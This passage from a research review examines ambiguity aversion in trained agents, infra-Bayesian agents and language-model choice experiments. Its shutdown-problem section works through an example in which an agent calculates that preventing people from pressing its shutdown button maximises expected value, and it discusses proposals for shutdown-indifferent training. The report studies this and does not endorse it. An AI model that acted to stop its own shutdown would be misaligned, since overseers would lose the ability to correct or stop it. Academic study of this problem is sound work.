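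Another agent, the meta-policy, then learned to choose between urns using the average and spread of the ensemble's valuations. Its training also included blue marbles, which were absent from the ensemble's training. In one version each blue marble was worth −1 point, so the meta-policy learned to count disagreement in the ensemble against an urn. In other versions blue marbles were worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

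The test used yellow marbles, new to both the ensemble and the meta-policy. One urn held only white marbles and the other a mixture. As the number of yellow marbles rose, agents that had done badly with blue marbles chose the white urn more often, and agents that had done well with them chose the mixture more often. The method also worked in a grid world, where an agent had 80 moves to collect 20 marbles. Agents with bad experience of unfamiliar marbles picked up fewer grey ones, which were new to them. They also picked up slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, which were harder to reach while avoiding both red and grey.

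To show what distinguishes ambiguity aversion, Grau-Moya and colleagues compare how several ideal agents would choose between two boxes of marbles. In the last row below, the first two agents assume that each unknown marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1. The ambiguity-averse agent is risk-neutral.

| Left box | Right box | Expected utility | Risk averse | Ambiguity averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
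| pays −0.4 on average | pays 0.4 on average | right | right | right |
| always pays 0 | pays −1 or +1 with equal odds | indifferent | left | indifferent |
| always pays 0 | unknown payoffs | indifferent | left | left |

An observer who saw only the last choice could not tell the risk-averse agent from the ambiguity-averse one.

The trained agents' choices are similarly hard to interpret, because an ordinary expected-utility agent would also avoid yellow marbles if it believed that unfamiliar marbles usually lose a point. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a second Ellsberg-style question, with the rewards of the two unknown colours swapped, would rule out such a belief. None of their five experiments includes this swap, so the results show that training can teach an agent to avoid unfamiliar things, but not that the agent has Ellsberg's preferences.

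The training recipe also does not guarantee the intended attitude. Agents trained with β set to zero should have been risk-neutral, but were only approximately so. Their choices also varied slightly with the order in which the description listed the marbles, so the experimenters averaged over 100 orders for each urn to reduce the effect. Anyone using such agents to check an elicitation method should therefore compare the method's results with the policy the agents actually learned.

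### How aversion changes with evidence

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that learning turns ambiguity into risk. Suppose a maxmin agent starts with two possible beliefs about an urn, that 10% of its marbles win or that 90% do, and gives each the weight of ten earlier draws. It values a bet on a winning marble at the worst case, 0.10. If it then sees 45 wins in 90 draws, Bayes' rule moves the two beliefs to 46% and 54%. The worst case is now 0.46, close to the value an expected-utility agent would use. A measurement of ambiguity aversion taken before the draws would therefore badly underestimate what the agent would later pay for the bet.

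This assumes that the agent gets the evidence. In another experiment, agents chose between the urns 20 times and saw only the marbles they drew. Whatever attitude their training had given them, they all chose the urn with identical marbles first, because one draw shows what all its marbles are. Their choices then diverged, and agents that had bad experience with unfamiliar marbles mostly stayed with that urn. An observer who saw only the first choice might have called every agent ambiguity averse. The later choices also show how aversion can sustain itself, since an agent that avoids an urn learns little about it.

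### A worst-case rule in the code

Researchers can also program the attitude directly. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world. Such an agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and otherwise plans for the worst one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept learning agent based on the theory (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

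One of their tests offers two levers, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The first pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. The second lever has the better worst case (0.4 against 0.3), so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls it. In any round, its expected payoff is at most 0.3 lower than the other lever's (0.4 against 0.7), while an agent that pulled the first lever could expect 0.5 less than the second would pay.

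The test gives little evidence about whether the worst-case rule is better than a sensible Bayesian one, because each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever. They also warn that the test does not show meaningful learning. The agent would keep pulling the second lever even if the first had paid more for a long time, because the higher payoffs could be a trap.

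The uniform-prior Bayesian and the infra-Bayesian agent choose the same lever, but their matching probabilities would differ. The Bayesian should be indifferent between a bet that the second lever pays and a known 60% chance of winning, and between a bet that it doesn't pay and a known 40% chance. For the infra-Bayesian agent, which values each bet by its worst case, the matching probabilities are 40% and 20%. The two probabilities add up to 1 for the Bayesian and 0.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent, and the 0.4 shortfall equals the width of the range in the code. An elicitation method that returned any other values for the infra-Bayesian agent would be faulty.

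In a second test, Aryal and colleagues let the agent learn. One lever paid 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world the better lever occasionally cost 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was better and the worst case for whether the world was risky. They measured each agent's regret, its expected shortfall compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world:

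| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protects against a badly wrong prior, but it leads to high regret when the world is usually safe. A regret of 39.6 equals pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent and the well-informed Bayesian behave almost identically, so their choices there would not show how each one handles ambiguity.

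### Keeping the plan after news

A maxmin agent that updates each of its probability distributions by Bayes' rule can drop its plan when it learns something. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering what it would have won in the cases that the news ruled out. Each hypothesis in its set consists of a probability distribution μ with a weight λ, and a fixed amount *b*. It values a plan with payoffs *f* at

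λ · E_μ[*f*] + *b*

and the agent uses the lowest such value in the set. After an observation, it keeps only the part of μ that fits what it has seen, and adds the expected payoff from the rest to *b*. It then rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their order.

In the two-stage urn with $100 on yellow, suppose *n* of the 60 unknown balls are black. When the agent learns "not yellow", it adds the expected winnings from yellow, $100 × (60 − *n*)/90, to *b*. A bet on black contributes another $100 × *n*/90, which brings the total to $66.67 for every *n*. A bet on red contributes $33.33, so its worst total is $33.33, when there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned. If yellow pays nothing, there is nothing to add to *b*, and the agent plans to bet on red and does so.

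The agent gives up consequentialism in the way Machina recommended, and after the news it still prefers the bet it planned. But its answer to a hypothetical question could depend heavily on the wording. If it were asked to choose between red and black for a ball already known not to be yellow, with no mention of the $100, it would choose red. Someone who relied on that answer would mispredict what it does in the full problem. This follows from the update rule alone, because Aryal and colleagues tested only one-step problems and leave multi-step decisions to future work.

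Other systems rebuild their beliefs when data arrive. A retailer might estimate demand again and draw a new range of possibilities around the estimate. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) contrasts this with updating each of the original distributions. The agent's later evaluation depends on when it last rebuilt its range, and a plan made with the old range may no longer look best. To predict such an agent's action from its plan, an observer would need to know its rebuilding schedule as well as its attitude to ambiguity.

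### Inferring preferences from choices

An agent's actions are hard to interpret if the observer does not know how the agent deals with its own inconsistency. Inferring preferences from actions alone is therefore not necessarily safer than relying on announced plans, even if those plans can mislead.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies this problem with simulated people looking for lunch. Their inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards, and involves no ambiguity. Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian cafe to donuts until they are close to a donut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the shop, and she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

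Someone who saw only Alice's route could explain it in several other ways. She might prefer that donut shop to a nearer one, not know that the nearer one is open, or move partly at random. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore wrote a program that calculates the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs, randomness and type of planner, given the route.

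In one test, an agent chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a version that ignored time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the program, because 54% is close to an even split and people's guesses are not a reliable standard. But the test shows that the option an agent chooses most often need not be the one it would choose in advance.

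More data does not always reveal what an agent prefers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. The agent divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent favours it. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and it would rather go home. A resolute agent joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. An observer could easily mistake the sophisticated agent for one that sees no benefit in exercise.

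Skalse and Abate prove that the difficulty remains even if the observer knows the type of agent, its discounting rule and the exact probability of every action. In almost any finite task, different sets of rewards can produce the same behaviour but imply different best policies for an agent that discounts consistently. So the observer may predict the agent perfectly in this task without knowing which policy would serve it best.

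Stated plans can help explain behavior even when they predict it poorly. If someone asked Alice at the start where she was going, she would name the cafe, even though she ends up eating at the second donut shop. A person who simply preferred that shop would name it, so Alice's answer helps explain why she eats there.

### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley derives an agent's behaviour from its preferences. He asks how to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His agents have preferences over lotteries, whose probabilities represent their own beliefs.

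In the basic case, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 4, and expects a 50% chance of shutdown if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the pressing and 90% if it tries to cause it. The expected values of the three actions are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the pressing. Thornley proves a more general result that doesn't require numerical values. Under his conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

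One of these conditions is backward induction. For each available action, the agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery the action gives it now. Without some such condition, the agent's preferences over final outcomes would not determine what it does at the button. A myopic agent that never considers its next choice doesn't satisfy the condition. A naive agent can satisfy it and still be wrong about what it will do if it stays on, because the condition covers only how the agent uses its predictions. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. This rules out a resolute agent that keeps to an earlier plan to leave the button alone after coming to prefer interfering.

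The theorem also assumes a single probability for each result. Suppose the agent in the example knows only that, if it interferes, the chance of shutdown is between 10% and 70%. At worst, interfering is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, less than the 7 it gets by leaving the button alone, so a maxmin agent leaves it alone. An expected-utility agent that settled on 40% would value interfering at 7.6 and do it. However, ambiguity aversion is not a reliable safeguard, because the same rule could favour interfering if the effect of leaving the button alone were uncertain instead.

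Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reassesses the argument without challenging backward induction, though he notes that some authors reject it as a principle of choice over time. He objects that the theorem leaves out how an agent responds to a request to shut down. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request might lead an agent to believe that continuing would be disastrous, or the agent might care about the request itself. The second possibility conflicts with Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about agents' beliefs and their respect for human preferences before it can support fears of a catastrophe.

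Thorstad also discusses an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Their training rewards an agent for making each possible length equally likely while collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has. The agents learned this almost perfectly in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that the training makes them less useful. In his example, pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent trained this way presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

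## How language models choose among risky and ambiguous bets

Developers rarely set a language model's attitude to uncertainty on purpose, so researchers infer it from the model's answers. Most take problems that psychologists and economists wrote for people, put them to a model many times and count the answers. The model's choices have no consequences, so almost all the results below concern stated preferences. Only a few of the tests involve ambiguity, but the others help to show how reliable a single answer is.

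### The known urn and the unknown urn

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) a choice between two urns. One holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds a total of 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. The model wins a prize, such as $30, if a red ball is drawn from the urn it picks. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the urns.

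Most of the models, which came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, picked the known urn almost every time. Tak and colleagues describe this preference as far stronger than the usual human one. One version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order in which the urns appeared, which at first made it seem neutral.

A general dislike of risk can't explain the result, because both urns pay either the same prize or nothing. When Qwen3-4B could write out its reasoning before answering, it also chose between sure amounts and gambles with known odds almost entirely by expected value. But the test includes only bets on red, so a low estimate of the number of red balls in the urn with unknown odds could also explain the choice. The prompt gives no reason for such an estimate, though a model may have learned the wariness of unknown odds that Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute to people from ordinary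 text.

To rule this out, an experimenter has to ask the question again with black as the winning colour:

| Choice when red wins | Choice when black wins | What could explain the pair |
|---|---|---|
| known urn | known urn | ambiguity aversion, or a tie |
| known urn | unknown urn | a belief that red is rarer, or a tie |
| unknown urn | known urn | a belief that black is rarer, or a tie |
| unknown urn | unknown urn | a liking for ambiguity, or a tie |

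Ties matter because an agent that thinks the unknown urn is half red values all these bets equally and may answer in any way. Raising the unknown urn's prize from $30 to $31 would break the tie. An agent with a single probability for red would then have to take the unknown urn at least once, since either red or black has at least a 50% chance. An agent that still took the known urn both times, in most runs of each question, would be ambiguity averse.

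The near-unanimous answers may also exaggerate the strength of the preference, because Tak and colleagues had the models output the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random. If a model that answers without reasoning gave the known urn a 55% probability in every version of the question, it would pick that urn every time under this setting, but only 55% of the time with ordinary sampling. The human figures are not directly comparable because they count how many people show a preference.

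The answers also shifted with the model's simulated mood. Sadness tends to make people less averse to ambiguity. When prompted to act sad, Qwen3-4B chose the known urn slightly more often. When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations, it chose that urn less often, especially when the prize was large.

It is not clear that models treat such questions as choices. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B could pick $20 or $30, or say that it was indifferent. It wrote that as an AI it had no preferences and could not receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then picked the $30. This is a single example, and its options involved no ambiguity.

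Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models sixteen classic problems, including an Ellsberg question, and collected 100 answers per model to each problem. They put all the choices in a problem into one prompt so they could see the pattern of answers within a run, which an Ellsberg test requires. However, the first answer is in the model's context when it gives the second, which may make the two agree, even though the prompt tells it to treat the scenarios separately.

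On six problems about preferences, newer and larger models answered more like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. These totals cover several biases, so they do not show how often the models made Ellsberg's choices. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility made its answers modestly more rational.

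### Words in place of odds

Outside the laboratory, people often describe odds in words such as "likely", which leave the probability vague. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested how this affects seven models:

1. The models chose between lotteries with numerical odds. The researchers used the choices to fit prospect theory, a description of human choice in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.
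2. For each of 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", the models chose between a known chance of a prize and a chance of the same prize that only the expression described. The known chance at which a model picked each option half the time became the expression's numerical value.
3. The researchers replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with expressions of about the same value, and asked again.

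The second step measures a matching probability, though Wang and colleagues do not call it that. If a model treats "likely" as equal to a 60% chance, it may interpret the word as 60%, or it may interpret it as 75% and give the bet less weight because the word is vague. An experimenter would also need the matching probability of the opposite event to tell these apart.

In the third step, the researchers rescaled the values of each pair of expressions to add up to 100%, which removes this evidence. For example, if a model's values for the two expressions in a lottery are 25% and 55%, rescaling turns them into 31% and 69%. This eliminates the 20-percentage-point shortfall, which might have been a sign of ambiguity aversion.

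Replacing the numbers with words changed the models' choices and the fitted parameters. A model with stable preferences would have chosen the same way if each expression had been equivalent to the number it replaced, but the replacements were only approximate. Prospect theory also described two of the seven models poorly even with numerical odds. Among the other five, the weight on losses relative to gains ranged from 0.01 to 4, compared with 2.63 for people, so the parameters may not measure a stable attitude. The researchers also told the two reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values, which they might otherwise have done.

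The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models dislike vague odds, though the British subjects who named lower prices for lotteries described in words may have disliked them. It is still a reason not to predict a model's choices in a conversation from its choices among lotteries with exact percentages.

### Independence with known odds

Puutio and Do collected 1,600 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a smaller GPT model and DeepSeek. One of their four tests used lotteries modelled on the Allais paradox, a violation of independence closely related to the common ratio effect. The models violated independence 36% of the time on average. Puutio and Do say this rate is close to human results and suggests that such irrationality comes from training models to predict the next token.

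Random error could also produce a violation rate of 36%. Suppose a violation means giving conflicting answers to two questions. A model that prefers the same side in both, as expected utility requires, but independently picks the other side by mistake 23.5% of the time in each, would give conflicting answers 2 × 0.235 × 0.765 = 36% of the time. Comparing the majority choice in each question, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose, would distinguish such errors from a real violation.

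In *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, an early version of GPT-3.5 violated independence in the opposite direction to people. An average that counts violations but ignores their direction would make such a model look human.

The results of Tak and colleagues are also evidence against blaming next-token prediction. All their models learned to predict tokens, but those that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms of expected utility more often. However, their independence test was easy. In their example, one option pays $30 with a 67% chance and the other pays $20 with the same chance, while both pay $10 otherwise. Even someone who shows the common ratio effect would answer this correctly. The prompt also told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so the test measured how well they followed an instruction rather than their default preferences.

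A model's choices between abstract lotteries may also be a poor guide to its practical decisions. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk (2025)* tested five models and found that the effect of presenting outcomes as gains or losses depended on the scenario in which the numbers appeared. A model that satisfies the independence axiom when choosing between lotteries may violate it when choosing between medical treatments with the same odds.

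### Reading preferences from a model's scores

With an open-weight model, researchers do not have to estimate its choice probabilities from repeated answers. Before each token, the model gives every possible token a numerical score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used these scores to study how models choose between investments. If *u*ᵢ is the score of answer *i* and τ is the temperature, the probability of that answer is

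P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

Economists use the same formula to model people who compare the utilities of several options and make random errors. They must infer people's utilities from choices, but a researcher can read a model's scores directly. This method works only when the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", so the model cannot reason first. For proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

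They described each investment by its expected return and its standard deviation, and checked six conditions for a stable preference:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| completeness | The model answers with one of the options offered. |
| reflexivity | The same investment gets the same score under any label or in any position. |
| monotonicity | The model prefers an investment that is clearly better. |
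| transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. |
| continuity | Small changes in an investment cause only small changes in the choice probabilities. |
| independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse investment does not change the relative odds of choosing the others. |

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the independence axiom for lotteries, despite the similar name. The models did almost perfectly on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and worst on reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They ranked the investments consistently, but how strongly they preferred one to another depended on how the menu presented them.

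This instability affects choices mainly when two options have close scores. Suppose the temperature is 1 and A scores 2 points higher than B. The model picks A 88% of the time. If moving A to another position lowers its score by half a point, that share falls to 82%. If A's advantage is only 0.2 points, the same move lowers its share from 55% to 43%, making B the majority answer. Bets on the known and unknown urns are close for any agent that is not strongly ambiguity averse, so irrelevant details of the prompt could easily decide them. A test of ambiguity should therefore vary the position and labels of the urns.

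All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk averse, to different degrees. Qwen3-4B was close to risk neutral when it reasoned about lotteries, so a model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it can calculate. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-weight model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. This is another way to produce an agent with a known attitude to risk, although they did it only for known odds.

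### Expected utility as the yardstick

Ambiguity aversion can look like noise on a measure of how rational a model is. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow the expected utilities calculated from its own probabilities and utilities. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and an agent with a larger α more reliably picks the best option by its own standards.

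Helzner applied the measure to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims in one task and Ellsberg-style urns in another, and looked for an effect of temperature on α. He found one in two of the four combinations of model and task. He warns that this is not a test of ambiguity aversion, because the formula assumes the agent has a single probability for each event.

Suppose an agent facing Ellsberg's original bets always chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". If the fitted probability of red is higher than that of black, the formula explains the first choice better but the second worse, by the same difference in expected utility. The best fit therefore makes red and black equally likely and both choices coin tosses, so an agent that never changes its answers would look as if it chose at random.

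Different beliefs and utilities can also explain the same choices almost equally well. Helzner found that realistic amounts of data gave a good estimate of α but left the beliefs and utilities uncertain. Someone could therefore learn that a model is fairly consistent without learning which beliefs and utilities explain its choices.

### One preference or several

A model may also have more than one set of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. No task involved gambles, and each had 50 items. The models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

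Suppose a model has one ranking and makes independent random errors. If it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately.

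Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several consistent rankings of the options and that different answers come from different rankings. They compare this to voters who each have a consistent ranking but whose majority votes favor A over B, B over C and C over A. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new answers better than a model with one. However, the statistical model used only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, so several rankings probably do not explain all the inconsistencies. The language models could also have compared different pairs of options by different qualities.

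If the same thing happens with ambiguous bets, a model's answer in one run would only weakly predict its choice in the next. Suppose that in 70% of runs a model uses a ranking that favours the known urn, and in the other 30% it uses one that favours the unknown urn. Its stated preference in one run and its choice in another would agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Asking more often would reveal the 70–30 split but not which ranking the next run will use.

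The rankings that Buchanan and Foster found were almost perfectly transitive. The investments in those rankings differed only in return and risk, whereas the people in the car dilemmas differed in many ways. Bets on urns are more like the investments, which is some reason to expect more consistent answers about them than about the car dilemmas.

Inconsistent preferences can also be exploited. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites researchers who constructed sets of bets on which language models were certain to lose, and series of trades that left the models worse off. Consistency alone is a modest achievement, because an agent can avoid such losses and still have goals that its owner dislikes.

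### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

The preference reversals that psychologists found in people also occur in language models. In a preregistered experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 considered 28 pairs of gambles with known odds. One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a larger prize. In separate sessions, the experimenter asked which gamble the model preferred and how much it would sell each one for. The experiment also included eight control pairs and used three formats, two levels of reasoning and ten repetitions, for a total of 25,920 calls.

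Since the answers came from separate sessions, the experimenter calculated how often a randomly chosen preference would conflict with a randomly chosen pair of prices. Suppose a model picks the safer gamble 70% of the time but gives it the higher price only 40% of the time. The answers conflict in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of combinations. Even if the answers were matched up as favourably as possible, at least 30% would still conflict. Averaged over the four models, the main format gave these results:

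| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices conflict | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the other higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the other higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible conflict | 34.2% | 27.1% |

One kind of conflict was four to five times as common as the other, and it is the kind that people show. If the models had answered at random, half of their answers would have conflicted, but the two kinds of conflict would have been equally common. The models also rarely made mistakes on the control pairs, where one gamble was clearly better. With only ten answers to each question, some of the smallest possible conflicts could be due to chance.

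More reasoning reduced the conflict in all four models but did not remove it. The conflict may arise because a question about price draws attention to the size of the prizes, as Tversky and colleagues concluded for people. But models may also have their own habits when naming prices. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an object such as a mug and the highest price they would pay for one. People usually ask for more than they would pay, but the models asked for less. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful makes models name prices that seem fair to the other person.

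The gambles had known odds, so the experiment does not show what happens under ambiguity. It is still a reason to use matching probabilities rather than prices when measuring a model's attitude to ambiguity. An agent that prices its options when it plans and then picks one directly could also depart from its plan just because the format changed.

### Odds described and odds shown

An AI agent often has a record of past results instead of a stated probability. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested both formats on 20 models and 360 people in the United States, using variations on three pairs of gambles. Some prompts stated the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from the same gamble.

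The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff, whatever the order of the options. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, did so much less often, and their choices depended on the order. Comparisons of open-weight models that differed mainly in their training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference. Neither group behaved much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and the human subjects' choices was 0.42.

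When the prompt listed past payoffs, all the leading models moved away from maximising expected payoff and became more like people. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. The human subjects, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected payoff.

A record of payoffs leaves some doubt about the true odds, so this test comes closer to ambiguity than most tests with known odds. If the true chance of winning is 70%, the share of wins typically differs from it by about 10 percentage points in 20 plays and by about 5 in 100 plays. A model might choose differently because the sample was lucky or unlucky, because it miscounted the wins, or because it tends to avoid uncertain odds. Comparing a record of 14 wins in 20 plays with one of 70 wins in 100 would help separate these explanations, since only the amount of evidence differs. Ge and colleagues used records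 of both lengths but combined them in their main results.

Their results still matter for plans, because a conversational model might plan with stated odds and later choose after reading a log of outcomes. Its choice could differ from its plan even if the log matched the odds exactly.

Asking for an explanation also changed what the models chose, especially the conversational models. Their choices usually followed expected payoff most closely when the prompt asked for a one-sentence justification, rather than a mathematical one or none. Asking a model to explain its preference may therefore produce a different preference from the one it would otherwise act on.

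### Plans in ambiguous decision trees

No published experiment appears to have given a language model an ambiguous decision tree, recorded its plan, and compared that plan with what the model chose when it reached the later decision. *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* included some of the components in 2023, with problems about the sure-thing principle and bets nested inside other bets.

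*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models stick to their plans. Models received a series of observations while navigating a drone, sorting patients by urgency or managing investments. They then stated how risky the situation was and made a decision. Most gave similar assessments and decisions when the researchers repeated a task, although Grok 4's decisions varied more, as did Qwen3-Max's assessments in the drone task. But repeating a task shows only that a model makes the same decision at the same point, so a naive agent that always drops its plan in the same way would look perfectly consistent.

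Other multi-step tests do not measure whether a model keeps to an earlier plan. Puutio and Do measured "sequential rationality" by whether models cooperated in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating. A model might cooperate there because it values fairness, without abandoning any plan. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) studied what models' choices in a multi-step job search reveal about their preferences, but those choices alone do not show whether a model departed from an earlier plan.

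An experimenter could start with the two-stage urn, asking the model for a plan and then for a later choice, and repeat the test with a known number of black balls to see whether any switching came from ambiguity. It would also help to change the colours, numbers and story, because models have probably read many descriptions of Ellsberg's urn and may repeat the answer people usually give.

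## Whether stated preferences predict choices with consequences

A language model that picks the known urn in a prompt wins and loses nothing, so its answer is only a stated preference. To find out whether such answers predict behaviour, researchers compare them with "revealed preferences". Economists have used this term since Paul Samuelson's work on consumers in the 1940s for preferences inferred from what people actually choose. In studies of language models, it covers several different things:

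- a decision in a more detailed hypothetical scenario
- a choice between two tasks, one of which the model then has to perform
- the effort a model puts into a task when some outcome depends on the result
- moves in a game, where each choice affects the payoffs and the later rounds

This report counts a decision in a hypothetical scenario as a stated preference. Few of the studies involve unknown odds, and each measure would need changes to show how an agent treats an ambiguous option.

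### General principles and specific scenarios

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that models endorse with their decisions in specific cases. One of its 23 general questions is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one or two other people, and the model decides what the car should do. Gu and colleagues gave the models ten paraphrases of each general question and compared how often the answers favoured each principle with how often the decisions in the scenarios did.

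The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the six questions about risk, the average difference was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of these questions, GPT-4.1 always favoured one principle in general and always favoured the other in the scenarios.

Some of this difference is noise. If a model chose every answer by coin toss, two sets of ten answers would still differ by about 18 points on average, because the measure ignores the direction of the difference. Some differences are also not contradictions. For example, one general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter and chooses which of two women he likes. A model can give different answers about people in general and about Peter without being inconsistent.

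Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise the more basic objection that the "revealed" condition is itself hypothetical. The model had no reason to think it was really steering a car. The results therefore show that a model's general answers poorly predict its specific answers, but they don't show how it would act.

These results may also understate how consistent an agent would be in a single conversation. Gu and colleagues started a new session for every prompt because a model that has already endorsed a principle tends to adjust its later answers to fit it.

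Unknown odds would make the comparison harder to interpret. If a scenario describes an investment without giving the chance of success, the model has to assume one, and it may assume different chances for a pharmaceutical company and a restaurant. Its choices could then differ between the scenarios even if its attitude to uncertainty was the same in both. Asking the model whether it is generally wise to avoid risk also wouldn't show whether it treats unknown odds differently from known ones.

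### Answers of "equal" and "it depends"

Most of these studies force the model to pick one of two options. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model doesn't have to choose. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time. The models also decided 3,000 written dilemmas in which the possible actions favour different values. Each stage gave a ranking of the values, and the researchers measured agreement between the two rankings on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

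In some versions the models could also answer that two values were equal or that it depended on the situation. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Comparing the values | Deciding the dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| forced choice | forced choice | varied widely between models |
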